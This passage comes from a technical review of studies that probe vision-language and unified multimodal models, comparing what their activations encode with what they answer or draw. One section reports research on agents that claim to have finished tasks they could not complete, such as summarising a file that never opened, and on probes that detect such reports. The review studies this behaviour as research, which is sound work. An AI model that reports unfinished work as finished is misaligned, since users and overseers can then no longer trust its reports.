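| Real, 14 to 20 repetitions | Qwen3-VL | 13.43 | 3.54 |
| Synthetic, all counts | Cosmos-Reason2 | 7.75 | 0.62 |
| Synthetic, all counts | Qwen3-VL | 7.77 | 0.59 |

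The comparison is useful because the linear probe and the model's output layer have the same form. After a normalising step, the output layer scores each token with a weighted sum, just as the probe scores each count. The output layer could therefore do anything the probe does, given suitable weights.

But the output layer doesn't have the probe's weights. The researchers fitted the probe to one question, using 1,000 correct answers, while the output layer uses a single set of weights for everything the model writes. The result shows that an output layer of the same kind with different weights could report the count more accurately, but not that the model had reached that count and then gave a different one.

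The probe also had the advantage of training on clips spread evenly across the counts from one to 20. Always answering "10" on such clips would give an average error of 5.0, which is lower than that of Qwen3-VL's own answers. The probe's errors on real clips, 2.49 and 3.05, should therefore be compared with 5.0, and they are still clearly lower.

The models also need several tokens to write numbers above nine, so the second digit comes from a later activation that the probe didn't read. Khoshnoodi and Bargal therefore also compared the models' scores for the words "one" to "twenty". The highest-scoring word was "fifteen" for Qwen3-VL and "eighteen" for Cosmos-Reason2, whatever the video showed. This fits Khoshnoodi and Bargal's view that the models default to a few numbers. But the prompt asked for an integer, and scores for words may be a poor guide to how the models choose digits.

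It is also unclear whether the probe reads a count. Longer clips tend to contain more repetitions, but the researchers showed that clip length alone can't explain the probe's accuracy. They also made synthetic clips, such as a flashing disc or a bouncing ball, that all last four seconds. Length then gives no clue to the count, but speed determines it exactly, since three flashes a second always means 12 flashes. On the real clips, a linear probe could estimate the count quite well by adding together clues about speed and length, even if the model had never combined them.

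The near-perfect scores on the synthetic clips should make us more suspicious. By default, the models received 16 evenly spaced frames. Between two frames, a disc that flashes 20 times goes through one and a quarter cycles, and one that flashes four times goes through a quarter of a cycle, so the two clips can produce the same 16 pictures. Unless the models received more frames, the probe must have used something other than the visible repetitions to tell such clips apart.

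### Amplifying the decoded answer

If the right answer is present but the output layer gives it too little weight, strengthening it should help. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with a matching task. The model sees two pictures of the same squiggles in different positions. One squiggle in the first picture is labeled, and the model has to choose its exact copy from four options, A to D, in the second.

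Qwen3-VL-8B chose the correct answer 41% of the time, while a probe on the activation at the answer position reached 64%. Zhang also fitted a correction to the model's scores for the four letters, to test for a simple bias such as a preference for "A". With this correction, the probe was still 21.3 points ahead. This makes the gap more convincing than the one in RepProbe, whose main comparison did not include such a correction.

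The next step was to find the directions in the activation that the probe uses. If $P$ extracts the part of the activation $h$ that lies along those directions, the edit is

$$h \leftarrow h + (\gamma - 1)Ph.$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes that part, and setting it to 2 or 4 makes it two or four times as strong. None of these edits changed accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points in either model Zhang tested, and edits along random directions did no worse. The same was true on another task, in which the model had to match a point between two photos of the same scene and usually succeeded. Zhang concludes that the decoded signal is not on the path that produces the output.

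The conclusion is reasonable for this layer and these directions. If the model were merely using the signal too weakly, making the signal four times stronger should have improved its answers. A different edit to the layer had a small effect. When Zhang added the direction that favours a particular letter, at eight times the natural size of the probe's signal, the squiggle answers switched to that letter in 2.8–3.8% of cases, compared with at most 0.4% for random directions. Other layers might carry the same information in a form that the model uses.

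The study found a different problem when the two pictures showed different objects of the same kind and the model had to match corresponding points on them. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 43.8% of the time and the probe at the answer position 43.3%, so there was no hidden answer to recover there. A readout that compared the activations at the marked locations scored 16.3 percentage points higher than the probe. The network therefore had the information, but it had not reached the answer position.

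Zhang then trained only 32 attention heads that compare the two images, and accuracy rose from 43.0% to 71.2% on a fresh set of pairs. Training the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers raised it to 67.7%, so most of the gain didn't depend on choosing those particular heads. If researchers had used only the readout at the marked locations, both failures would have looked like a model that had the answer and didn't give it. But that readout was perfect on the squiggles only because the copies were identical pixel for pixel.

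### From "decodable" to "the model knows"

*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (Dai, Wang and Xie, 2026) reports similar evidence but does not conclude that the models knew the right answer. The VLMs looked at a grid of cards that listed items' prices, weights, colours and compatibility, and had to choose a set that satisfied every rule. Qwen2.5-VL-3B correctly answered every question about the individual cards in 362 of 400 grids with eight items, but chose a valid set in only 5.8% of those 362.

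The researchers trained probes on the activation at the end of the prompt. One kind of probe predicted whether a given item belonged to the correct set, and its AUC with eight items was 0.685 to 0.729, depending on the model. Another predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and its AUC was only 0.521 to 0.611. So the activations contained more information about the solution than about whether the model would find it.

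Dai and colleagues give two reasons why this doesn't mean the model had solved the puzzle. The model may not use the information, and separate predictions about eight items may not form a valid set. A third reason is that the probes could do fairly well even if the model encoded no part of a solution. Cheap and light items are presumably more likely to belong to a valid set, so a probe that only read prices and weights should do better than chance.

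They also tried to repair wrong answers by patching. They altered puzzles by making one item outside the correct set look attractive, but kept it incompatible with the others so the solution stayed the same. They then selected the cases in which the model solved the original puzzle but failed the altered one. With four items, replacing all of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's prompt activations at the first layer tested with those from the original puzzle repaired 96.0% of the failures, while activations from an unrelated puzzle repaired none.

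The high rate at the first layer means little, because replacing everything so early is almost the same as showing the model the original picture. The patch still repaired 87.9% of failures at layer 24 but only 3.0% at layer 27. By then, the positions where the model writes its answer had probably already received most of the relevant information from the prompt. Zhou and colleagues found their sharp change at about the same depth in the same model. But the patch uses activations from a successful run, so it can't show that a failed run contained the solution.

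Sometimes a model has not worked out the answer yet. Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, tested four VLMs on simple visual judgments, such as which side of a picture has more dots. The models averaged 87–91% without writing out any reasoning. On a question that combined several such judgments and had two possible answers, they averaged 58.6%. Before the models started writing out their reasoning, a linear probe for the combined answer was not consistently accurate either. As the reasoning went on, the probe became accurate, and so did the answers the models gave when the researchers interrupted the reasoning to ask for one.

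Saying that a model "knows" something should therefore require more than evidence from a probe. The model should at least be able to use the information, for example to answer the same question in a different format. Changing the format can also show whether the original format caused the wrong answer.

### When the scorer is wrong

The format of the answer options can matter a great deal. In *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision–Language Models* (2026), Frontera Del Valle asked VLMs where an object was in each of 200 photographs, with nine locations to choose from. Only the descriptions of the locations changed. Some were in English, such as "top-left", and others were coordinates, either in pixels or on a scale from 0 to 999. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

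| Model | English | Pixels | Scale from 0 to 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 68.5% | 20.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| InternVL3-2B | 46.0% | 13.5% | 19.0% |

Qwen3-VL-4B can report objects' locations well in English, but someone who tested it only with pixel coordinates might conclude that it couldn't locate them. If a probe then recovered the locations, the result would look like another case of a model that encodes the right state and gives a different answer. Each of the two Qwen models did best with the kind of coordinates that its developers had used in training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored below chance on the 0–999 scale partly because it often treated those numbers as pixels.

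Adding the English name to each pixel coordinate raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score from 20.0% to 39.0%. Frontera Del Valle then attached the wrong names to test whether the model was reading the coordinates at all. The model followed the coordinate in 16.0% of cases and the name in 25.0%, so it had partly been using the names in place of the coordinates rather than to interpret them.

This is a real limitation, since the model can't make good use of pixel coordinates. But five other apparent failures in the same study were mistakes in the scoring:

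- One model answered "Green" with a capital letter and a leading space, while the scorer looked only at the probability of "green".
- For two models, the first token was the same for every numbered option, so a score based on that token couldn't distinguish the options.
- The answer key named some colours differently from the model's own earlier, consistent naming, and marked the model wrong.
- The scorer compared a position in the shuffled list of options with a position in the original list, which made four models look as though they were guessing.
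- A limit of eight tokens cut off a model that writes hidden reasoning before its answer, so the scorer received nothing.

None of these errors was visible in the scores. The researcher found each of them by looking at what the model had actually written.

Studies that compare a probe with an answer are especially vulnerable to scoring errors, because these lower the model's apparent accuracy but not the probe's, creating the gap that the researchers are looking for. As a precaution, the banana study checked six spellings of each colour, and Zhang chose a format in which nearly all the probability went to the four letters. Researchers could also ask each question in several formats and count a failure only if the model answers incorrectly in most of them.

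### Agents that report unfinished work as finished

A text agent's report on its own work is also a readout, and it can be wrong in a similar way. If a user asks an agent to summarise a file that won't open, the agent may say that it couldn't read the file, or it may write a plausible summary from general knowledge and present it as a summary of the file.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, call this completion unfaithfulness. They give each episode two labels, $\phi_{\text{exec}}$ for whether the agent completed the task as required and $\phi_{\text{report}}$ for whether its final report claims or strongly implies that it did. Each label is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and an episode is unfaithful if

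$$\phi_{\text{exec}} < \phi_{\text{report}}.$$

To label large numbers of episodes, the researchers built tasks that the agent couldn't complete as instructed, for instance because a necessary file was unavailable. $\phi_{\text{exec}}$ was always 0 for these tasks, and people read the final reports to decide $\phi_{\text{report}}$. An agent that used another source still counted as faithful if it clearly disclosed this. The researchers also added similar tasks with working tools and kept the episodes in which the agent succeeded. They ran three language models under prompts that pressed the agent to finish, took a neutral tone or asked for honesty. This gave 3,210 episodes, of which 940 were unfaithful.

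Their definition of faithfulness compares the agent's report with what happened, not with the agent's latent state. If that state wrongly encoded the file as having opened, the agent's claim of success would count as unfaithful even though it matched the state.

The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict unfaithful episodes from the agent's activations. The probe combined activations from the first step, a few recent steps and the last step, each recorded at the end of the input, before the agent wrote anything. It could therefore make its prediction before the agent wrote its final report. On average, its AUC was 0.086 higher than that of the best language model judge. They report that the probe also worked across prompts and on kinds of task left out of its training.

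The probe may be useful as an alarm, but it is less certain what it detects. All of the unfaithful episodes came from tasks with something missing or broken, whereas many of the faithful ones had working tools, so a probe could distinguish some of them just by detecting that a tool had failed. The probe also worked on new prompts, which makes it less likely that it simply recognises the prompt that pressed the agent to finish. But tools failed under all three prompts, so it could still be detecting tool failure. The critical comparison is between honest and false reports on the same impossible tasks.

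When the probe's score passed a threshold, the system asked the agent to check its claims against its own record of the task. This reduced unfaithful reports by 40.6% on average. The record contained the failed attempts to open a file, so the agent could have corrected its report by rereading them. The improvement therefore doesn't show that its activations had already encoded the failure.

Progress reports can fail in ways other than falsely claiming success. In one experiment in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), a program stopped an agent if it left out a required progress marker or claimed to have finished too early. Missing markers ended 22.7% of the runs and premature claims only 1.6%. In many of these cases, the check stopped the agent before it could finish the work.

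Researchers could test more directly whether an agent misreports a failure that it has registered. They would train a probe on honest episodes only, to tell from the activations whether a tool had worked, then apply it to episodes with false reports. If the probe still detected the failure, the agent's activations would contain information that its report contradicts. Researchers could then patch in activations from a successful run, and from another failed one, to see whether that information affects what the agent reports.

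## Comparing what a model says with what it draws

A unified multimodal model both answers questions about images and generates them. Researchers can ask such a model where a cup is on a table, ask it to draw the same table, and compare the answer with the drawing without examining the network's internals. But most of the recent benchmarks built on this idea only measure how often both outputs are right.

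### What the two paths share

Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, sort these models into three designs:

- One token stream. A tokenizer turns images into tokens, and a single transformer predicts the next token, whether it belongs to a word or a picture. Chameleon and Janus-Pro work this way.
- A shared transformer with diffusion. One transformer processes text and images together, but it writes text token by token and draws by diffusion. BAGEL is the best-known example.
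- A language model that feeds a separate image generator. A VLM reads the request, and a small adapter passes its activations to a diffusion network that does the drawing. Qwen-Image passes on the VLM's last activations. BLIP3-o adds learned queries, which are extra input positions that collect information for the generator.

In the last design, the generator may draw the wrong thing even when the VLM has the right state. The other two designs share more, but not always everything. *Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Zekas and colleagues, 2026) points out that Janus-Pro encodes images differently for understanding and for generation. The paper also describes a fourth kind of model, MMaDA, which uses diffusion for text as well as images.

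### From a photograph to an agreement score

Wang, Zekas and colleagues built XTC-Bench to measure whether the two paths agree about the same scene. It works in five steps:

1. One network finds the objects in a photograph and another proposes relations between them, such as "on" or "holding". A large VLM checks the relations and adds attributes such as colour and material. The result is a scene graph, which lists the objects, their attributes and their relations. The 2,000 photographs yield over 31,000 facts.
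2. Software turns each graph into a prompt that describes the whole scene, and into a set of questions that each ask about one fact.
3. The model under test draws a picture from the prompt. Separately, it looks at the original photograph and answers the questions.
4. The software from the first step turns the drawing into a second scene graph and matches its objects with those in the first.
5. A language model compares the drawing's version of each fact with the reference, does the same for the model's answer, and gives each a score from 0 to 5.

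Let $g_f$ and $u_f$ be the drawing's and the answer's scores for fact $f$, divided by five. Continuous Cross-Task Agreement is

$$\text{CCTA} = \frac{\sum_{f\in F} w_f\left(1-|g_f-u_f|\right)}{\sum_{f\in F} w_f},$$

where $F$ is the set of facts and every weight $w_f$ is 1. An accurate drawing ($g_f=1$) and a poor answer ($u_f=0.4$) give an agreement of 0.4. A second version, AW-CCTA, multiplies each term by the average of the two scores, so that a model gets no credit for being wrong both ways. In this example it gives 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

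The paper's abstract mentions one commercial system and its main text mentions two. The researchers tested two but calculated agreement for only one, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other was a pair of OpenAI models, GPT-5 for answers and GPT-Image-1.5 for drawings, which they used only as a reference for each task.

### Agreement or accuracy

CCTA compares how well the drawing and the answer each match the reference, not how well they match each other. If a car should be red, and the model draws a green one and answers "blue", both outputs score 0 and the formula counts this as full agreement. Wang, Zekas and colleagues interpret MMaDA's combination of high agreement and low accuracy as "consistent hallucination", but its drawings and answers may be wrong in different ways. People's ratings of consistency correlated with CCTA at 0.79. But the raters saw the reference fact and were asked whether both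 outputs were correct or both hallucinated, so they could also have counted two different errors as consistent.

The next table includes two figures calculated from the accuracy scores alone, where $G$ is a model's average drawing score and $U$ is its average answering score. If the two scores were unrelated and every fact was either right or wrong, agreement would be $GU+(1-G)(1-U)$, and AW-CCTA would be $GU$, the share of facts that the model both drew and answered correctly. Partial credit could only raise the agreement figure.

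| Model | Drawing ($G$) | Answering ($U$) | CCTA | CCTA if unrelated | AW-CCTA | $GU$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.795 | 0.740 | 0.706 | 0.642 | 0.623 | 0.588 |
| BAGEL | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.675 | 0.601 | 0.569 | 0.525 |
| BLIP3-o | 0.545 | 0.692 | 0.598 | 0.517 | 0.423 | 0.377 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.499 | 0.681 | 0.573 | 0.500 | 0.390 | 0.340 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.499 | 0.659 | 0.585 | 0.500 | 0.377 | 0.329 |
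| Tar | 0.518 | 0.580 | 0.600 | 0.503 | 0.358 | 0.300 |
| Show-o2 | 0.465 | 0.605 | 0.582 | 0.493 | 0.333 | 0.281 |
| MMaDA | 0.265 | 0.380 | 0.630 | 0.556 | 0.144 | 0.101 |
| Show-o | 0.060 | 0.503 | 0.509 | 0.497 | 0.054 | 0.030 |

These comparisons are approximate because the averages don't all cover exactly the same facts. Agreement is at most about 0.10 above the figure expected if the scores were unrelated, and some of that excess may come from the facts, since an unusual object is hard both to draw and to recognise. The researchers conclude that consistency is an independent dimension, because neither drawing nor answering accuracy reliably predicts it alone. But the two together predict it very well, and the product $GU$ ranks the nine systems in exactly the same order as AW-CCTA.

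Two separate models could also do well on this test. GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.804 for drawing and GPT-5 scored 0.684 for answering. Even if those scores were unrelated, the pair's CCTA would be about 0.61 or higher, above that of six of the eight open models. This is possible because the prompt already contains every fact. A model can draw a red car because the prompt includes the word "red", and answer "red" because the photograph shows a red car. Neither output shows whether the model uses one state to represent the car's colour in both tasks.

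Errors in the scene graphs can also change the score. In early runs, the researchers' VLM sometimes labelled metal objects as wooden. If it did this to a table, the prompt would ask for a wooden table, and a drawing of one would score 1. A model that looked at the photograph and correctly answered "metal" would score 0, so the benchmark would record a false disagreement. In a check of 200 samples, people rated the reference graphs 94% accurate.

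The paper reports no such check for the graphs parsed from drawings, where mistakes matter more. The software matches objects only if their labels are identical, so a drawn couch that it labels "chair" counts as missing. For matched objects, the relations in the drawings scored above 0.84 for every model. Most of the variation in drawing scores therefore comes from objects that a model didn't draw or that the software didn't match.

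### Whether training objectives explain it

Wang, Zekas and colleagues also conclude that agreement depends on how tightly training couples the two tasks. They base this on the average AW-CCTA of three model families. The four models they call purely autoregressive averaged 0.387, the three that combine next-token prediction with diffusion averaged 0.319, and MMaDA scored 0.144.

This is weak evidence. BAGEL, the best open model, belongs to the middle family, and without Show-o that family would average 0.451 and come first. The "purely autoregressive" family also includes BLIP3-o and OmniGen2, which Niu and colleagues class as language models feeding a diffusion generator. The families also differ in data, size and age, and nobody retrained a model with a different objective to isolate the effect.

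*STBridge* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such an experiment. The researchers gave BAGEL a picture and an editing instruction, and asked it to describe the edited picture and to produce it. Across 400 cases, the description and the picture often shared the general idea but differed in objects, attributes, positions and small details. Sometimes BAGEL described the edit correctly but failed to draw it, and sometimes it drew the edit but left it out of the description. The researchers then trained BAGEL using the same target image for both outputs, and report that the gap narrowed. The training also improved BAGEL's scores on separate tests of understanding and editing, so some of the new agreement may again come from each output being right more often.

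### One question, two forms of answer

XTC-Bench gives the drawing path a prompt and the answering path a photograph. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, avoid this difference with a benchmark called GapEval. Each of its 646 questions has the same input whether the model answers in words or with an image. For example, a picture of a person comes with either "Who is he?" or "Generate an image of him." In another question, the picture shows three ducks and two birds, and the model has to swap the numbers, in words or in a new picture.

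The gap score treats each model as having two abilities, one for text and one for images. The chance of a correct response is $\sigma(\theta-\beta)$, where $\theta$ is the ability, $\beta$ is the difficulty and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The score converts the difference between the two abilities to a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is better. The paper's text mentions nine unified models, but its results list eleven. Their scores range from 50.6 for GPT-Image-1 to 89.5 for OmniGen2, with BAGEL at 71.5.

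The score is hard to interpret. EMU3.5 was right on 3% of the counting questions in text and on none in images, yet its gap for that category was 93.2. The raw percentages are more useful:

| Model and category | Right in text | Right in image | Right in both | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, world knowledge | 88.2% | 58.5% | 52.2% | 51.6% |
| BAGEL, following instructions | 59.2% | 75.7% | 46.4% | 44.8% |
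| GPT-Image-1, world knowledge | 95.9% | 68.0% | 66.7% | 65.2% |
| GPT-Image-1, reasoning | 73.0% | 56.1% | 51.0% | 40.9% |

Whether BAGEL gets a question right in text barely predicts whether it will get it right in an image. The link is clearly stronger only in the last row. But according to a caption in the paper, the text in the GPT examples comes from GPT-5 mini and the images come from GPT-Image-1. If the scores come from the same pair, the smallest gap and the strongest link in this table come from comparing two separate models, and the link may only mean that some puzzles are harder than others.

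*Unison* (Liu, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) compares the outputs directly. The model answers a question about an image, then draws a picture from that image's caption, and a judge model answers the same question about the drawing. The two answers must match and be correct to score, so a model that counts six people where there are five, and then draws six, gets zero. This rule is sensible for rewarding good models, but it discards the cases that would tell us most about whether the outputs come from a shared state. If a model made the same unusual mistake in both outputs, and the caption didn't suggest it, that would be much better evidence of a common source than two correct answers.

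The last measure is the share of questions that a model gets right both in words and in its drawings. For all 15 models, this score is within two percentage points of the product of the two accuracies. D-DiT scores 58.1% and TokenFlow 44.5%. The difference in how often their drawings were right (65.0% against 47.1%) is enough to explain this gap, though Liu and colleagues suggest that D-DiT is more consistent because its design is more unified.

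### When the prompt doesn't contain the answer

Niu and colleagues prevent copying by asking for drawings that the prompt doesn't describe. In the arithmetic task, a model has to draw 3 − 2 erasers. In the symbol task, the model is told that A stands for 1 and 1 stands for a cat, and has to draw the animal that A represents. Both possible objects appear in this prompt, so each set of rules comes with two requests, and the model has to get both right.

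They also tested whether facts learned in text carry over to drawings. They invented ten characters and trained the models on text-only questions and answers about them, such as what Kaelorix's favourite fruit is. They kept a trained model only if it answered every question about the character correctly in text. Then they asked it to draw the fruit, or to draw the character who matched a description. BAGEL had two attempts at each kind of task, one direct and one after writing out its reasoning:

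| Task | Direct | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, easiest to hardest | 0.07, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.60, 0.44, 0.23 |
| Symbols, easiest to hardest | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.75, 0.57, 0.46 |
| From a character's name to a portrait, fruit or flower | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| From a description to the character | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The arithmetic and symbol results show that BAGEL can draw the right thing once it has written down what to draw. They don't show that it had already worked out the answer when it drew without writing first, because the comparison doesn't include text answers given without written reasoning. The scoring was also strict, so a picture of the right animal with a stray letter in it counted as wrong.

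The invented characters are better evidence, because the models had passed a test of the same facts in text. BAGEL could give Kaelorix's favourite fruit as a strawberry in text, so the network contained the fact, and it could presumably draw a strawberry. But when asked to draw Kaelorix's favourite fruit, it usually drew something else.

BLIP3-o scored highest without written reasoning, with 0.16 overall against 0.04 for Janus-Pro. Niu and colleagues attribute this to its learned queries. When they decoded the queries into words in one example, the character's attributes appeared in the middle queries and the favourite fruit in the last. But all the scores are consistent with 50 drawings per model, and if that was the number, BLIP3-o was right eight times and Janus-Pro twice, which is too few to rank designs.

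Further training can partly teach BAGEL to draw correctly without reasoning in writing first. The researchers collected drawings that BAGEL had made correctly after written reasoning, removed the reasoning, and trained the model on the requests and drawings alone. Its score without reasoning on the easiest arithmetic rose from 0.07 to 0.29. On the symbol tasks it reached 0.64, 0.46 and 0.27, but only when training moved from easy problems to hard ones. When training started with the hard ones, the model learned to draw the same object regardless of the rules.

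### Two states or one weak path

Suppose a model is shown a table, and its text places the cup left of the box but its drawing places the cup on the right. The model may have two conflicting estimates of the cup's position, or it may have one estimate, "left", that the drawing path doesn't receive or can't render correctly.

It would help to have the model draw the scene many times, because a diffusion model starts from random noise and may place the cup differently each time. If half of the drawings put the cup on the left, the drawing path probably has no information about its position. If nearly all put it on the right, researchers could mirror the scene and have the model draw it again. If the cup then switches sides, the drawings must depend on something in the network that tracks the scene, and not just on a tendency to draw cups on the right. Researchers could also say in the prompt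 that the cup is on the left, to check that the generator can draw it there at all.

The last step is activation patching, in which researchers would find activations that control the spoken answer, replace them with those from a scene where the cup is on the right, and check whether the drawing changes too. If both outputs change, they share a state at that point. If only the answer changes, the paths to the two outputs have already separated there, though they may still share a state earlier in the network. XTC-Bench can't distinguish these cases, and Wang, Zekas and colleagues say that finding where the paths diverge would require looking inside the models.

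Different tests support different explanations. The results for the invented characters fit a single store of facts that the drawing path has trouble using, since writing the fact down was often enough to fix the drawing. Wang, Chen and colleagues argue instead that the text and drawing paths store knowledge separately. They trained three models on about 100 new or altered facts, using only text answers or only images. When they trained BAGEL and OmniGen2 to name objects wrongly, such as calling a banana an apple, the models learned the new names but their drawings hardly changed. Training Show-o's drawings had little effect on its answers.

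That doesn't show that the original knowledge was stored twice. A model can learn to say "apple" in response to a banana by changing only the last step before the word, without changing how it represents bananas. In that case, a model that still drew bananas would be drawing from the unchanged representation.

### Orca and the claim of one latent state

*Orca* (Orca Team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) describes a model built so that language, images and robot actions are all readouts of one "world latent". The researchers start from Qwen3.5, a vision-language model, and train it on three tasks: predicting the next frame of a video, predicting a frame from a neighbouring event given a description of that event, and answering questions. In the first two tasks, the model predicts an image encoder's output for the frame instead of its pixels. The researchers then freeze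 this backbone and attach the readouts. Text comes from the language model's output layer. Images come from Stable Diffusion 3.5, with an adapter and a small set of additional trained weights. Actions come from a new network trained on 200 demonstrations for each of five tasks.

The tests show that the frozen activations contain useful information for each readout. The four-billion-weight version of Orca averaged 51.8 on four tests of video and spatial understanding, against 46.7 for Qwen3.5 at the same size. On the team's own benchmark for predicting images, it averaged 59.8, against 56.1 for the best rival. That lead is less certain, because the four AI judges gave Orca scores from 44.0 to 67.9, and its image readout had trained on videos of similar interactions.

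The action result is the most convincing. The researchers attached the same kind of action network to Qwen3.5 and Orca and trained both networks the same way. The network scored 10.5 points for partial progress with Qwen3.5 and 32.4 with Orca, although Orca's own training had included no robot actions. Only 6% of attempts succeeded completely, about the same as the 5% for π0.5.

None of these results tests whether the three readouts come from the same state. Each score comes from a separate set of tasks, and the readouts use different activations. The action network reads one set of learned query positions, the image generator receives a predicted latent for the target frame, and text comes from the positions where the model writes. These activations could disagree, like the image and memory parts of the robot's network in the cup example. The team also reports that the language, image and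 action scores traded off against each other during training, especially in the smaller model. That is compatible with either a single state of limited size or three sets of features sharing limited space.

Orca would be a good model for testing agreement because its backbone stays frozen for every readout. Researchers could run the trial with the cup behind the box and take a sentence, a picture and a reach from the same backbone. At the positions that show the scene, they could then patch in activations from a run in which the cup went elsewhere. If there is one world latent, all three outputs should change to match the cup's location in that run.

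## Whether imagined visual steps are used in reasoning

BAGEL drew more accurately after writing out its reasoning. Some models do the reverse and produce visual steps before a written answer. A person might picture a shape turning to work out which of four others is a rotated copy of it. Several VLMs do something similar, called latent visual reasoning. Before answering, the model generates a few vectors that it was trained to make close to the image features of a helpful picture.

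Researchers often describe these vectors as the model's mental image or visual memory, although nobody sees a picture. If that were right, the vectors would be a convenient place to read a world model, because the imagined scene would always appear at a known position. The evidence so far is mostly against this description, with a few exceptions among models trained or built differently.

### How a model produces a latent step

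A VLM normally converts its last activation into a word and takes that word as its next input. In latent visual reasoning, it writes a marker that opens a latent block, then skips the conversion and feeds the activation itself back in, often for six to 12 steps. A second marker closes the block, and the model resumes writing words. The vectors inside the block are called latent tokens.

Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, describe how four such models learn this. Each training example includes an intermediate image, usually a crop of the part of the picture that matters for the question. An image encoder, or a "teacher" version of the model, turns the crop into target vectors $z^*_k$, known as oracle tokens. If the model's own tokens are $\hat z_k$, the loss is

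$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \frac{\gamma}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell(\hat z_k, z_k^*),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ penalises wrong words, $\ell$ measures the distance between two vectors, $K$ is the number of latent tokens and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term. A later stage usually drops that term and trains the model only to answer well.

### Two links in a chain

In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat the process as a causal chain, $X \to Z \to Y$, from the input (an image and a question) to the latent tokens to the answer. An imagined picture can contribute only if the tokens depend on the input and the answer depends on the tokens. Neither is guaranteed, because the model can also answer directly from the original image.

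For the first link, the researchers gave two models, Monet and LVR, 100 varied questions and compared the latent tokens. Tokens at the same position were very similar across questions, even for different kinds of task, and the similarity increased later in the block. The tokens within a block also converged, by the second step in LVR and the fifth in Monet. Activations for ordinary text did not converge this way. A third model, Mirage, which had learned to plan routes around holes in a frozen lake, showed much the same pattern.

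High similarity between the tokens doesn't rule out a small difference that matters, because a large component common to all of them could hide it, as with the simulated runner's speed. Subtracting the average token before comparing them, or training a probe on them, would be a better test.

To test the second link, Li and colleagues replaced every latent token in Monet with the same fixed vector. Accuracy rose from 82.7% to 83.3% on V\*, a test of fine detail in large photographs, and fell by a point or less on two other benchmarks. In the final version of Mirage, replacing the tokens with random noise lowered accuracy only from 77.0% to 76.2%. Setting them close to zero cut accuracy to 35.5%, but the model had started repeating itself, so the drop reflects that breakdown rather than the loss of an imagined picture.

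In another test, Monet received its latent tokens without the image and had to answer 30 new questions about the same part of the scene. It did worse than models that guessed from the question alone, though it got 23 right when it had the image. The test is small, and Monet had never learned to answer without an image, so its failure doesn't prove that the tokens contained no information about the scene.

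### Imagining in words

As an alternative, Li and colleagues trained a model called CapImagine to describe the intermediate image in words. It scored 85.9% on V\*, compared with 79.6% for a version of Monet trained on the same examples. When another language model rewrote CapImagine's descriptions to lead to a wrong conclusion, accuracy fell to 22.5%.

CapImagine depends heavily on what it writes, but its test isn't directly comparable to Monet's. The researchers replaced Monet's tokens with something uninformative and CapImagine's words with something misleading. A model that ignored the first kind of replacement might still follow the second.

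A model can also depend on a step without benefiting from it. When the researchers replaced the descriptions in the training data with a single placeholder, the resulting model still scored 82.7% on V\*, compared with 76.4% for the original VLM. It therefore achieved about two-thirds of CapImagine's improvement without any description of an imagined picture.

### Supplying the right picture

Monet and Mirage may have ignored their latent tokens because the tokens were poor. Viveiros and colleagues tested this on VisCoT, a dataset that includes the correct crop for each question. They replaced the latent tokens of LVR, LanteRn, ILVR and Monet with good ones, called oracle tokens. They also tried uninformative replacements (tokens from an unrelated picture, zeros or random noise) and removing the latent tokens entirely.

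| Model | Own tokens | Oracle tokens | Best uninformative replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 62% | 63% | 64% |
| LVR | 73% | 77% | 78% |
| LanteRn, before reinforcement learning | 78% | 79% | 80% |
| LanteRn, after | 83% | 83% | 82% |
| Monet, before reinforcement learning | 76% | 77% | 78% |
| Monet, after | 83% | 86% | 85% |

Even the correct picture gave almost no advantage over the best replacement. Some replacements did harm, such as zeros, which reduced the earlier version of Monet to 41%, but skipping the latent block left it at 78%. The same pattern appeared on V\* and on BLINK, a test of visual perception. In each of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, at least one replacement did not do significantly worse than the model's own tokens. V\* has only 191 questions and the BLINK tasks 265, so those tests could have missed small benefits, but the test on VisCoT used 3,000.

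Viveiros and colleagues blame the training data. A crop contains nothing that isn't in the original picture, so a model can learn to answer just as well without it. To check this, they trained one copy of LanteRn with oracle tokens and another with meaningless placeholders, and both reached 79%.

They then hid the relevant part of each picture during training, so that only the oracle tokens contained it. The model trained this way scored 75% with oracle tokens and 59% to 61% with uninformative ones. The second link can therefore hold when the tokens supply information that the training pictures lack.

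Hiding part of the picture is artificial, so LanteRn was also tested on a purpose-built puzzle with Tetris-like shapes. The model receives a shape, a rotated copy of it and a second shape, and has to choose which of four options shows the second shape after the same rotation. After training on 4,000 puzzles, it scored 86% with oracle tokens and 25% to 30% with irrelevant ones. Guessing would score 25%.

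But in the paper's sample puzzle, the intermediate image is the second shape already rotated, so it shows the right answer without its colour. The 86% shows that LanteRn can match an internal picture to an option. LanteRn failed at the rotation, which is the part that needs imagination. With its own tokens it scored 33%, about the same as a model trained with placeholders (34%).

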